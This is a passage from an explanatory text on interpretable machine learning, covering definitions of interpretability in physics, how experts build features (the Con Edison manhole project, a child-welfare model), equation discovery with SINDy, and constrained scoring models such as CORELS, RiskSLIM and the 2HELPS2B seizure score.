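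An equation can be sparse without having a known mechanism. In another of their thought experiments, software finds an equation for the concentration *c* of a substance in a moving fluid, at position *x* and time *t*:

∂*c*/∂*t* + λ₁ ∂*c*/∂*x* − λ₂ ∂²*c*/∂*x*² − λ₃*c* + λ₄ |∂*c*/∂*x*| *c* = 0.

The first term is the change in concentration over time. The next three describe the current carrying the substance, the substance spreading out, and a chemical reaction. The last term multiplies the concentration by how steeply it changes from place to place. It corresponds to no mechanism the researchers know, so they can't say what it means even if the equation predicts new data well.

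Conversely, Rowan and Doostan consider one formula interpretable even though nobody could tell how it behaves by looking at it. The formula, which they take from the literature, has several exponentials nested inside a logarithm. A sparse neural network produced it for a material that stretches and springs back. Rowan and Doostan call it interpretable because engineers know that it represents the energy the material stores when deformed. They would still do so if a general neural network with no sparsity represented that energy instead.

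Based on these examples, they define a learned model in the physical sciences as interpretable if it can be derived from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical component of a model derived from those principles. The terms for current and diffusion meet the first condition because physicists can derive them from the conservation of mass. The formula for stored energy meets the second because the theory of deformable materials includes such a formula but doesn't specify its exact form, which has to be measured.

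The second condition is hard to accept outside physics, and perhaps within it. A network with a million weights could meet it, although nobody could follow its calculations or see where they might go wrong. Knowing what a number means is different from knowing how a model arrived at it. The parole board in Glenn Rodríguez's case presumably knew what a COMPAS score was supposed to measure, but that did not help him show how a wrong entry had affected his score.

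The definition also varies within physics. An engineer may treat classical thermodynamics as basic, while a statistical physicist derives it from more basic principles. Rowan and Doostan accept that a fitted law for a material may therefore be interpretable to the engineer but not to the physicist. This supports Rudin's position, since even a definition written for the physical sciences has to be adjusted for each branch.

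### Two words for two questions

Physicists could instead use separate words for following a calculation and for connecting it to knowledge in their field. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output, and explainability as the ability to map that understanding onto existing knowledge in the relevant field. By these definitions, the formula *u* = *aF* − *bF*² is equally interpretable for the beam and the test, but explainable only for the beam.

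Gambhir and colleagues' main example is Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two masses is *GMm*/*r*². They consider the law equally interpretable whether *G* has its measured value of 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or is exactly 1 in the same units. A reader can tell from the form alone that doubling the distance *r* divides the force by four, and that the formula becomes unreliable as *r* approaches zero. The reader can also predict closed orbits without any data. None of this depends on the value of *G*, so they call interpretability "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic".

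Even a model that humans made can be interpretable in this sense and still unexplained. Astronomers use simple formulas with a few adjustable numbers to describe how the density of a dark matter halo, the invisible mass around a galaxy, varies with distance from the halo's centre. They know how each number changes the curve, but not why halos have curves of that shape.

The boundary is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Gambhir and colleagues say that users decide what they can interpret, and a user's training in physics surely affects this. They also include reading *G* as "the strength of gravity" in interpretability, though this requires some knowledge of gravity. Whether people can follow a calculation and whether it agrees with established physics should still be treated as separate questions, because they need different evidence. The first requires studying both the people and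 the calculation, while the second requires comparing the calculation with the physics.

The table applies both sets of definitions to the examples. The verdicts are inferences, except where Rowan and Doostan discuss the case themselves.

| Model | Rowan and Doostan: interpretable? | Gambhir and colleagues: interpretable? | Gambhir and colleagues: explainable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for the beam | Yes | Yes | Yes |
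| Same formula for the test | No | Yes | No |
| Stored energy as a large neural network | Yes | Barely | Partly, since its role is known |
| Fluid equation with the unfamiliar term | Not the last term | Yes | Not the last term |

The meaning of "explainable" varies between authors, so readers who move between fields need to be careful with it. Rudin associates the word with models built afterwards to imitate opaque ones, and would prefer to call most of these imitations "summaries of predictions". Kovalerchuk and colleagues call a model explainable if a specialist understands what it means and how to apply it, but doesn't yet see it as consistent with knowledge of the field. They call it explained once the specialist accepts it as both consistent with that knowledge and accurate. Their "explainable" is therefore close to what Gambhir and colleagues call interpretable but not explainable.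 Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, treat "interpretable" and "explainable" together because neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on a systematic distinction. Calling a network explainable may thus mean that its behaviour fits known physics, or only that someone has fitted a simpler model to its outputs.

### Can a discovery be both new and interpretable?

Rowan and Doostan define interpreting a model as deriving it from basic principles. They conclude that nobody can interpret a newly discovered basic principle, because there is nothing more basic to derive it from. Interpretable discovery would then be limited to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, work on well-defined problems within an accepted framework.

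Rowan and Doostan use the historical example of Johannes Kepler, who had published three short laws of planetary motion by 1619. Papers on equation discovery often cite these laws as the kind of result researchers hope to find. But Kepler didn't know why planets move in ellipses and didn't have the modern concept of gravitational force. About 70 years later, Isaac Newton derived the laws from his mechanics and the inverse-square law of gravity. According to Rowan and Doostan, Kepler's laws became interpretable only then.

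How much this conclusion rules out depends on what it means that a model "can" be derived. If a derivation only has to exist, even if nobody knows it, then Kepler's laws were interpretable from the start, and a new result can be interpretable. Rowan and Doostan seem to mean that scientists must have the derivation, since they say that an equation *becomes* interpretable. In that case, an equation can be uninterpretable until scientists derive it. The conclusion is then true of discoveries that depend on unknown principles, but it follows from the definition, not from evidence about how people make discoveries. A result can still be both new and interpretable if known principles imply it and nobody had noticed.

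Gambhir and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They think a genuine discovery has to be both highly interpretable and highly explainable, because people can recognise it as a discovery only by comparing it with what they already know. Suppose that software analyses data on gravity and returns the potential energy

*V*(*r*) = −*GMm*/*r* + α/*r*³.

Newton would have recognised the first term but not the second. He would have had to decide whether the second term meant that the software measured simplicity poorly, that the model deserved less trust, or that his own theory was incomplete. General relativity has since provided a correction for orbiting bodies that depends on distance in the same way as the second term.

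The disagreement is partly about how a result must connect to existing knowledge. Rowan and Doostan require it to be derived from that knowledge, while Gambhir and colleagues also accept a clear conflict with it. The gravity example favours the second view, because Newton could use the familiar term to see exactly which part is unfamiliar. Similarly, the three familiar mechanisms in the fluid equation make it clear that the last term is the unfamiliar one. It therefore seems better to ask which parts of a discovery people can interpret than to judge it as a whole.

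Rowan and Doostan go some way towards this themselves. They think a sparse equation is valuable even when nobody understands it, because someone may later derive it. They see little hope of deriving the long chain of operations in a deep network. Kepler's laws were compact enough for Newton to derive, which helped confirm his mechanics. On this view, sparsity makes an equation more likely to become interpretable but isn't enough to make it so.

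Experience so far does not settle the question. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, define interpretation as translating learned concepts into language that humans understand, and expect it to reveal concepts that humans would not have discovered alone. Gambhir and colleagues report that machine learning has already helped physicists find new things, including a way for surveys of galaxy clusters to calibrate themselves. But they answer "not yet" to the question of whether explainable AI has itself explained anything novel in high-energy physics. Rowan and Doostan's argument implies this result, but it could also be because most of the field's effort has gone into making measurements more sensitive.

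### Would it be better to drop the word?

If "interpretable" has so many meanings, researchers might do better to talk directly about what they want from a model, as Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Krishnan first argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Defining it as "understandable" only raises the question of what understanding an algorithm involves. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as having few rules, correctly defines it.

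It is also unclear what people are supposed to understand. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, lists three candidates: the prediction itself, the process that produced it, and its justification. Krishnan stresses that a causal account of a process may not justify its result. For example, when you ask someone why they gave an answer, you want their reasons, not an account of their neurons firing. The objection is most persuasive for neural networks. In the three-rule list from Broward County, "more than three prior offences" is both the cause of a prediction and the reason for it, though whether that reason justifies keeping someone in jail is a separate question.

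The second part of Krishnan's argument is that people often want interpretability for the sake of another goal, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, which they may be able to achieve in other ways. By treating opacity as the problem, they overlook solutions that don't involve interpretation. In the COMPAS dispute, for example, researchers found the score's uneven errors by comparing predictions with arrests, without needing the formula.

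Beisbart and Räz think it is too quick to conclude that people should pursue these goals without reference to interpretability. They first suggest that interpretability may be valuable in itself, because understanding is one of the ultimate aims of science. This reply is weak, as they recognize, because scientists want to understand the phenomena they find worth studying, and these need not include every model they use. They also discuss the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that an opaque model can improve scientists' understanding of a disease such as melanoma, provided that good evidence connects the model to the disease. If Sullivan is right, scientists can reach even the goal of understanding the world without fully understanding their models.

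Their second reply is better. Interpretability, like money, may be useful for many purposes, even though people could in principle achieve each one some other way. This matters most when people can't list their goals in advance. An auditor who compares error rates can detect the kind of discrimination they thought to measure, but someone who can read the whole model may also notice a mistyped entry, an absurd threshold or a missing factor that nobody had thought to look for. Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument that designers cannot write down everything they care about leads to the same conclusion.

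Wetzel and colleagues reply to Lipton and Krishnan that people can interpret even complex neural networks in various respects. This shows that research on interpretation can succeed, but it doesn't answer the point that some goals may not require interpretation. Krishnan also acknowledges, in a passage Pedeferri quotes, that the paper "does not make a decisive case" for everyone to abandon the concept.

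Several authors have kept the word "interpretability" while adopting much of Krishnan's focus on goals. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity in medical models a problem insofar as it may keep the models from working reliably in new settings or keep clinicians from making good decisions with them. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) would judge interpretability research by how far it enables concrete decisions and interventions outside the research. But researchers who focus on goals still need definitions. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez points out that if the aim is for people to understand a model, researchers first need an account of what understanding it means.

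### What a field has to specify

Rudin and the advocates of general definitions disagree less than they seem to. A definition such as C(S, P) can have the same form in every field, but it can't be applied to a particular model until someone specifies the people and the material. The result is still objective, because, as Beisbart and Räz argue, people care about different aspects of interpretability, but whether a model has a given aspect is a matter of fact. Researchers in a field have to settle at least four things before calling a model interpretable.

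Rowan and Doostan assume the user is a scientist trained in the methods and theories of the relevant field. Their conclusion about the beam would not hold for someone who has never heard of elasticity.

A user's task may be to predict, to find errors, to contest a decision or to learn about the world. Gambhir and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which findings would lead users to trust, change or discard the model. Otherwise, users may accept findings that confirm their expectations and explain away the rest. If no finding would change what they do, they may not need an interpretable model.

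Barbiero and colleagues describe the user as having a fixed vocabulary of terms with agreed meanings. Those meanings include units, as an example from Kovalerchuk and colleagues shows. If a linear model uses an object's length and weight, switching from decimetres to metres multiplies the coefficient of length by ten. Length may then look more important than weight, although the predictions are the same. Kovalerchuk and colleagues are right that users cannot judge importance by comparing raw coefficients. They also conclude that weighted sums of unlike quantities, such as blood pressure and temperature, have little real meaning. This goes too far, because such a sum can have a clear meaning as a risk score.

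**The limit on complexity.** Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, each perfectly clear, that no human could meaningfully process as a whole. The limit on complexity depends on the other three choices, including how much time the task allows.

For the test formula, the users might be teachers, the vocabulary might be hours and marks, and the limit might be two terms. If the formula fits past results well, the teachers can follow it and use it to estimate the results of students who study for up to 20 hours. But to decide whether a student who has already studied for 25 hours should stop, they would need to know why the curve turns down, which the formula doesn't explain.

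## How do experts shape the inputs a model reasons with?

Teachers can use the formula for test results because its input is hours of study. If the input were labelled "x12" and nobody knew where it came from, teachers could still do the arithmetic, but they wouldn't know what a student should do differently or whether a value of 25 was a typing error. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) conclude from projects in five fields that models are "only as interpretable as their features".

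A feature can be written in plain English and still be unclear. One of these projects involved social workers who decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse. A linear regression on more than 400 handmade features gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, and a display showed how much each feature contributed. Zytek and colleagues found that most of the social workers' confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the regression or the type of explanation. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed unrelated to abuse. A score based on only five such features would be just as puzzling.

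### From a patient's record to features

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which emergency patients will become critically ill. Its doctors first have to define "critically ill." "Moved to intensive care within 48 hours" is easy to find in the records, but it depends partly on whether a bed was free, so the model would partly predict the supply of beds. "Died or needed a ventilator within 48 hours" depends more on the patient's condition.

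The doctors then choose which quantities to use. They should keep only those available when the model makes its prediction. For example, a blood test done only in intensive care would predict admission there almost perfectly in old records, but no new patient would have a result yet.

The table follows one imaginary patient, who arrives on 10 March 2026. The cut-offs are illustrative.

| Raw record | Doctors' decision | Feature |
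|---|---|---|
| Born 2 June 1950 | Use age on arrival | Age: 75 |
| Pulse 120, systolic blood pressure 100 | Divide pulse by pressure, with a cut-off at 0.9 | Shock index: 1.2 (high) |
| Temperature 38.6 °C | Count 38 °C or more as fever | Fever: yes |
| Lactate: blank | Record that there was no test | Lactate tested: no |
| Bed number 14 | Leave out | None |

Doctors use the shock index, which is pulse divided by systolic blood pressure, because people who lose a lot of blood tend to have a fast pulse and low pressure. A patient with a pulse of 120 and a pressure of 160 has an index of 0.75, which is below the cut-off. A rule about pulse alone would treat this patient the same as one whose pulse is also 120 but whose pressure is low enough to put the index above the cut-off. An algorithm could approximate the ratio with many separate tests on pulse and pressure, but the model would be longer,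 and a doctor might not recognise the ratio in it.

Cut-offs discard information. Patients with indexes of 0.89 and 0.91 are put in different groups, while patients with 0.91 and 1.2 are put in the same one. The loss is easier to justify if the cut-off matches a distinction that users already make. The social workers often relied on age bands based on child development, such as infant, toddler and teenager. Similarly, Zytek and colleagues note that in a dataset on forests, "foothills" and "alpine" are more informative to an ecologist than "2,525 to 3,192 metres", a band that software produced by dividing the elevation range into equal widths.

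The blank lactate result is the hardest entry to handle. Many algorithms can't accept blanks, so analysts often impute a value, which means filling the blank with an estimate such as the average. If the average is 1.8, the patient appears to have a normal result from a test that nobody did. Experts who monitor satellites had this problem with a display that didn't distinguish real readings from imputed ones, so they asked for the imputed values to be marked.

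Recording "not tested" is more accurate, but the feature then partly records a doctor's opinion, because doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are worried about a patient. If the hospital started testing everyone, the feature would lose that information, and the model's predictions could get worse even though its formula had not changed.

### The New York City power grid

In 2004, the power company Con Edison and Columbia University began to test whether the company's historical records could predict failures in New York's grid. Part of the project concerned manholes, where worn insulation on low-voltage cables can cause fires and explosions. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) describes how the team ranked manholes by risk so that the company could decide which to repair first. The risk score was a simple weighted sum of features,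 but producing useful features was much harder than adding them up.

The data came from records kept for purposes other than prediction. The main evidence of past events was trouble tickets, the shorthand notes that dispatchers typed when something went wrong. Dispatchers wrote "service box" in at least 38 ways. The cable records came from the accounting department, and Rudin recalls that some dated back to the 1890s. The team also had five years of inspection reports.

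To count the cables in each manhole, the researchers had to match the accounting records to a separate table of manhole locations. A direct match on manhole identifiers worked for only about half of the cable records, so they standardised the spelling and allowed for clerks who had entered the code of a neighbouring block. If they could identify only one end of a cable, they chose the nearest plausible manhole for the other end, because main cables have limited length. These steps raised the share of matched records to about three-quarters. The researchers then plotted the resulting cable lengths, found that about 5% were too long to be real, and used those cases to find more matching errors.

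Event locations needed similar work. A ticket could contain a misspelled street address, a manhole number in the text, or both. The researchers converted the address to a map position and discarded the match if it was more than 200 metres from the manhole listed in the ticket.

The researchers also had to decide which events were serious, because no field in the tickets recorded this. At first they relied on the dispatchers' codes for explosions, fires and smoking manholes, but the labels experts gave after reading the tickets did not match these codes. The researchers then used the text to sort tickets into serious events, possible precursors and non-events. They looked at the ticket's length, phrases such as "SMOKING LIGHTLY", and any mention of cable sizes, which indicated that a crew had replaced a cable. This sorting determined both what the model had to predict and which past events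 counted as warnings.

The engineers expected predictions over about 60 days to be useful, but the researchers found it almost impossible to predict manhole events on that timescale. Insulation can take months or years to break down, so the researchers switched to predicting events over a year. For the high-voltage cables called feeders, the engineers thought some readings might be informative only shortly before a failure, so the researchers rebuilt the features for past failures to describe that period.

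Experts also supplied ready-made combinations of measurements. "Load pocket weight", for example, is a weighted score of open switches, open fuses and other signs that an area is having trouble getting power. Where records were missing, the researchers sometimes relied on company history. They inferred the type and manufacturer of a cable joint from its installation date, assuming crews had followed the policy at the time.

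### Fitting, reading and repairing

The team fitted a model, studied its results with the engineers, repaired the data and fitted the model again. The top of the ranking needed particular attention because false matches tended to collect there. A component wrongly matched to several extra failures would look exceptionally dangerous.

Checking a single manhole originally took days. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool that produced a profile of any manhole. The team used the tool to remove outliers and misleading features and to judge the model's quality. Rudin and colleagues report that the experts' suggestions usually led to changes in how the data was first handled and cleaned, rather than in the learning algorithm.

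Rudin later wrote that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed version of the dataset, while interpreting and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022), a report on a lecture by Rudin, similarly says that the team found no difference in performance between models ranging from the most basic to the most powerful.

Neither account quantifies the gains from reprocessing. The feeder project gives some idea of how much a system can improve over several years. In 2005, the 15% of feeders ranked most at risk accounted for less than 30% of failures, but by 2008 they accounted for more than 60%. We can't attribute all of that improvement to reprocessing, because other parts of the system may have changed too. The 1% figure comes from comparing algorithms that all received features people had already worked on, so it doesn't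 show that a simple algorithm would have matched a powerful one on the raw tickets.

In the best test of the manhole model, the researchers ranked 27,212 manholes in the Bronx using data through 2007 and part of 2008, then compared the ranking with events in 2009. Of the 18 manholes that had a serious event, 8 were in the top 10% of the list, where a random ranking would have put about two. The ranking was clearly informative, but 18 events are too few to estimate its accuracy precisely. AIhub suggests that acting on the top 10% could have prevented up to 44% of events. That figure assumes that every repair would have worked, and the company would have had to act on 2,721 manholes to reach those eight.

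Later work on the same grid refined one of the most obvious features, the number of past events. *Reactive point processes* (2015) found evidence that the effect of a past event wears off. Two manholes that have each had three events may therefore have quite different risks if one had them last year and the other a decade ago.

### Features that stand in for something else

The most dangerous mistake in feature construction is to include a feature that looks meaningful but stands in for something else. In the manhole data, the share of neutral cables, which normally carry no current, was such a feature. After a serious event, crews often replaced cables and added more neutral ones. The cable records were a recent snapshot and did not show what each manhole had held earlier, so a high share of neutral cables could be the result of a past event.

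Suppose a manhole catches fire in June and a crew adds three neutral cables in July. If an analyst uses a December snapshot of the cables to "predict" the June fire, neutral cables will look like an excellent warning sign, even though the crew added them because of the fire. Rudin and colleagues concluded that they could not use neutral cables to predict failures.

Mistakes in recorded times can have the same effect. Some of the grid records didn't make clear which time zone they used, so the consequences of a failure could appear to come before it. The models then predicted failures perfectly by using those consequences. Perfect accuracy makes people suspicious, so this mistake is easier to catch than a feature like neutral cables, which improves accuracy by a believable amount.

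One feature in the child welfare model significantly lowered the predicted risk when two parents' dates of birth were missing, and one expert could not imagine why missing dates would protect a child. Zytek and colleagues do not identify the cause. Perhaps staff record fewer details when a case looks minor, in which case the feature would reflect their first impression. The expert could question the feature only because the display showed its name and effect.

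But a readable name can also make a misleading feature more convincing. Someone who knows about electricity but not about Con Edison's repairs could easily invent a reason why extra cables make a manhole dangerous, which they wouldn't do if the feature were called x12. People who know how the records were made are best placed to catch the mistake, and the most useful question to ask them is whether anyone could have changed the value after the outcome occurred.

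### Which features do users find interpretable?

Zytek and colleagues think the phrase "interpretable feature" is too vague, and they divide it into several properties. The most relevant to users are these:

- A readable feature uses words or codes that the user knows. "Age" is readable, but "M_miss_DOB" is not.
- A human-worded feature is phrased as the user would naturally phrase it. The social workers preferred "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings: FALSE".
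- An understandable feature is a real-world quantity that the user can reason about. The logarithm of humidity is readable but may not be understandable.
- A meaningful feature is one that the user has reason to connect with the outcome. The missing dates of birth failed this test.
- A trackable feature comes with a link to the raw data behind it.
- A simulatable feature can be recalculated by the user from the raw data. "Test grade over time" doesn't qualify, because it could mean the slope of a trend line or the difference between the latest grade and the average.

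Different users need features with different, sometimes opposite, properties. Zytek and colleagues suggest that the overloaded social workers would benefit from a single count of abuse referrals instead of separate counts for physical, sexual and emotional abuse. But in a project with six clinicians on complications after heart surgery, some summary features were harder to interpret than the original signals. The clinicians were used to seeing a patient's pulse over time, and an average pulse hid its rises and falls. Security analysts likewise found raw logs of internet activity more useful than features computed from them, because the analysts had to investigate the specific addresses a computer had contacted.

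Developers can sometimes keep two versions of a feature, one suited to the algorithm and one to the user. The model may calculate with a standardised age, such as 1.3 standard deviations above average, while the display gives the age as 75. This is harmless if each version can be calculated from the other, but a user who sees only "elderly" cannot reproduce the model's calculation.

There is little experimental evidence for any of this. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers published since 2015 that mentioned interpretable features. Only 30 gave even a brief definition or measure, and only one measured interpretability in a user study. In that study, Yadav and colleagues gave 35 online workers the definition and formula of each feature and asked them to calculate its value for new data. The workers could do this without understanding why a feature matters. The taxonomy rests mainly on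 its authors' experience with users in five fields. That experience is good evidence that the problems occur, but it doesn't show how much fixing them improves people's decisions.

### Choosing the terms of an equation

In the physical sciences, analysts can supply the possible terms of an equation and let an algorithm decide which to keep. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced a widely used method of this kind called SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. It looks for an equation that gives a system's rate of change from its current state, in the following steps:

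1. Measure the state of the system at many times, along with its rate of change. If the rate has to be estimated from the measurements, smooth it, because small errors in position become large errors in speed.
2. Write a library of candidate terms, such as 1, *x*, *x*² and sin *x*.
3. Calculate every candidate at every time. This gives a table Θ with one row for each time and one column for each candidate.
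4. Find the coefficients ξ that make Θξ as close as possible to the measured rates, by ordinary least squares.
5. Set every coefficient smaller than a cut-off λ to zero.
6. Fit the remaining terms again, and repeat the last two steps until the set of terms stops changing.

A skydiver's fall makes a small example. Let *v* be the speed in tens of metres per second. At speeds of 0, 1, 2 and 3, imaginary instruments record downward accelerations of 9.9, 8.7, 5.9 and 0.8 metres per second squared. These readings come from the formula 9.8 − *v*², with small errors added. With a library of 1, *v* and *v*², the first fit is

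acceleration = 9.865 − 0.085*v* − 0.975*v*².

With λ = 0.1, the algorithm drops the middle term. The second fit is 9.83 − 1.00*v*², very close to the true formula. Removing the false term also improved the other two coefficients.

Suppose the analyst had left *v*² out of the library. The best fit would be 10.84 − 3.01*v*, which misses each reading by about 1. The equation still looks physically plausible, because air resistance is proportional to speed for small, slow objects. The algorithm cannot flag a missing term, so the analyst would have to notice the size of the errors, or that gravity had come out as 10.84 instead of 9.8.

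The choice of units also affects which terms survive the cut-off. In metres per second, the first fit becomes 9.865 − 0.0085*v* − 0.00975*v*². The same cut-off of 0.1 would delete both terms for air resistance, leaving a model in which the skydiver accelerates forever. Brunton and colleagues recommend choosing λ by testing on held-back data and looking for the point at which further terms add little accuracy.

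In a test on the Lorenz system, three equations for a simplified form of convection whose behaviour is chaotic, SINDy found the right terms, with coefficients within 0.03% of the true values. The equations have seven terms in total, and the library contained more than 50 candidate terms for each equation. This was a favourable test, because the data came from a simulation and all the true terms were in the library. A larger library can also make the results worse. For a simple linear system with three variables, SINDy succeeded with polynomials up to the second or third order, but adding fourth- and fifth-order terms made the answer ambiguous because combinations of terms could match one another.

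Brunton and colleagues also ran a harder test, on a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder. They reduced the 292,500 numbers that described the flow at each moment to three. Two came from a standard compression method. The third was the shift mode, which earlier researchers had used in a model that resolved a roughly 15-year debate. From these three numbers, SINDy found equations with quadratic terms, consistent with the known equations of fluid flow. When the training data left out the period before the flow settled into its regular rhythm, SINDy found cubic terms instead and got the dynamics wrong.

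The analyst chose both the library and the three coordinates, so Brunton and colleagues understate the analyst's role when they describe their method as assuming nothing about the form of the equations apart from sparsity. Later papers are more explicit. *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018) says that success depends on measuring the right variables and having a rich enough library, and *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019) notes that the choice of library typically reflects some knowledge of the system. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) still treats sparsity in a suitable library as the central assumption.

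Symbolic regression gives the algorithm more freedom by searching over whole expressions. The analyst supplies building blocks, such as variables, numbers, addition and multiplication. In the common version, genetic programming, a program assembles many formulas from these blocks, tests them on the data, modifies them according to evolutionary rules and repeats until a formula is accurate enough. In the skydiver example, the analyst would not have to list *v*², because the program could multiply *v* by itself. It could also adjust a number inside a function, such as *k* in e^(−*kv*), whereas SINDy adjusts only the coefficients in front of its terms. Either method could have produced the formula for the beam.

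This freedom makes the search much larger. Brunton and colleagues consider symbolic regression hard to apply to large systems and prone to overfitting unless it also penalises complexity, and they say it takes a lot of computation, though they were promoting an alternative. Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson, whose work inspired SINDy, addressed overfitting by keeping only formulas that no other candidate beat on both simplicity and accuracy.

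Neither method can recover the effect of a quantity that nobody measured. For example, air is thinner at high altitude, so it slows a skydiver less. If the readings came from several altitudes and nobody recorded which, both methods would probably fit one average value for air resistance, and the formula would be wrong at the top and bottom of the fall.

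## How do experts restrict the form a model can take?

SINDy's library limits which terms an equation can contain, regardless of the data. Experts can similarly restrict other kinds of model. Even with good features, a model can combine age and pulse in a formula with hundreds of terms, or give a patient with a pulse of 121 a lower risk than one with a pulse of 120. Restricting the model's form before training can prevent such results.

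Rudin and colleagues describe the general problem as choosing, from a permitted class of models, the model *f* that minimises

average error(*f*) + *C* × penalty(*f*), subject to constraint(*f*).

The penalty discourages things such as extra terms, but the model may still include them if they reduce the error enough. The number *C* sets how large that reduction must be. The constraint allows no exceptions, even if they would make the model more accurate. Limiting the model to a permitted class, such as decision trees, also restricts its form. If the solution is still not interpretable enough to use, the experts have to revise the restrictions and try again.

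The table lists four common restrictions, where *b*ⱼ is the weight or number of points for feature *j*.

| Restriction | Formula | Knowledge it expresses | How developers enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few terms | At most *R* of the *b*ⱼ differ from zero | Users can check or remember only so many items | A price for each term, or a cap |
| Whole-number points | Each *b*ⱼ is one of −5, −4, …, 5 | Users add up the score by hand | A search over whole numbers only |
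| Additivity | score = *b*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … | Each factor adds the same amount whatever the others are | A separate curve for each feature |
| Monotonicity | *f*(*x*′) ≥ *f*(*x*) if *x*′ is higher in one feature and otherwise the same | Experts know the direction of an effect | Limits on signs, or on the order of a curve's values |

Experts limit a model's terms and points mostly to suit what users can manage. When they require a model to be additive or monotonic, they are usually assuming something about the world, and that assumption can be false.

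### A price for each term

Rudin treats the CORELS objective, which includes a penalty λ for each rule, as a special case of a general objective that also covers decision trees and other models. Suppose that λ = 0.01 and an algorithm has found three rules that misclassify 340 of 1,000 training cases. There are two candidates for the fourth rule.

| Model | Cases wrong | Error | Price of the rules | Total |
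|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rules | 340 | 0.340 | 0.030 | 0.370 |
| With a fourth rule that corrects 8 cases | 332 | 0.332 | 0.040 | 0.372 |
| With a fourth rule that corrects 12 cases | 328 | 0.328 | 0.040 | 0.368 |

The algorithm rejects the rule that corrects eight cases because it makes the total worse. The rule that corrects 12 improves the total, and one that corrected exactly ten would leave it unchanged. At λ = 0.01, then, a further term has to cut the training error by at least one percentage point.

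The penalty applies to the whole model, so the result can depend on whether the algorithm compares whole models or adds one rule at a time. Suppose two rules would correct six cases each on their own but 25 together. An algorithm that adds rules singly would reject both, because neither corrects enough cases to offset its penalty. CORELS compares complete lists, so it would accept the pair, which lowers the total to 0.365 (0.315 for errors plus 0.050 for the penalty).

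### Whole-number points

A scoring system needs few terms and whole-number points so people can add them up without a computer. Doctors have often made such scores by hand. Rudin recalls a collaborator who spent months adding and removing variables and rounding the results. Fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights is quicker.

Rounding a model's weights to whole numbers can make its predictions useless. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) rounded the weights of a model built from records of 41,188 marketing calls to predict who would open a bank account. Every weight was below 0.5 in size and rounded to zero, so the score gave every customer the same 11.9% chance.

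Developers can avoid this by multiplying all the weights by the same number before rounding, but that distorts the predicted risks. A person whose weights add up to 1 has a predicted risk of 73%. Multiplying the weights by five raises that person's total to 5 and the predicted risk to over 99%. The ranking barely changes, so the fault is easy to miss. In data on released prisoners, a score made this way ranked people almost as well as the best alternative, but its predicted risks were wrong by 24 percentage points on average.

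RiskSLIM, the method that Ustun and Rudin propose, restricts the points to whole numbers from the start. For person *i*, let *sᵢ* be the total of the points plus a whole-number constant, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The algorithm minimises

(1/*n*) Σ log(1 + e^(−*yᵢsᵢ*)) + *C*₀ × (number of items with non-zero points),

where *n* is the number of people and the points for each item must be whole numbers in a small range, such as −5 to 5. The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The first part of the formula heavily penalises confident mistakes. Predicting 95% for an event that doesn't happen costs about 3.0, while predicting 50% costs 0.7. This encourages good calibration, which means that events happen about as often as the score predicts. If users already know how many items they can accept, the developer can add a cap and make *C*₀ tiny.

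With 87 candidate features and 11 permitted values for each, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible sets of points before any cap, so the algorithm cannot try them all. The error forms a smooth bowl when plotted against the points, and RiskSLIM approximates this bowl with flat planes that touch it from below. Because the planes never rise above the bowl, the lowest value they allow is no higher than the true minimum. The algorithm divides the possible points into regions and calculates such a lower limit for each. When it finds a whole-number solution, it calculates the true error there and adds another plane. It discards any region whose lower limit is higher than the error of the best score found so far. Once no region could contain a better score, the algorithm has proved that its score is the best one allowed. Ustun and Rudin call this proof a certificate of optimality.

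Experts can add other requirements to the same search. They might require the model to include "male" or "female" but not both, or to use at most three age cut-offs. They can also require a predicted risk of at least 90% for people with a particular combination of conditions.

### A seizure score for hospital patients

Many critically ill patients have seizures with no visible signs. Doctors can detect them by electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, but continuous monitoring takes a lot of equipment and staff time. In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) used RiskSLIM to estimate who was likely to have a seizure. They analyzed 5,427 recordings of 4,772 patients at three American hospitals.

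The doctors chose 24 candidate variables that were common enough in the database and had known links to seizures. They merged EEG patterns that carried similar risks and rarely occurred together. They limited the model to six items and required the points to agree with medical knowledge, so that an earlier seizure, for instance, could not lower the predicted risk. The model is called 2HELPS2B, a mnemonic for its items.

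| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief runs of rhythmic discharges, which may be very short seizures | 2 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently | 1 |
| Any earlier seizure | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
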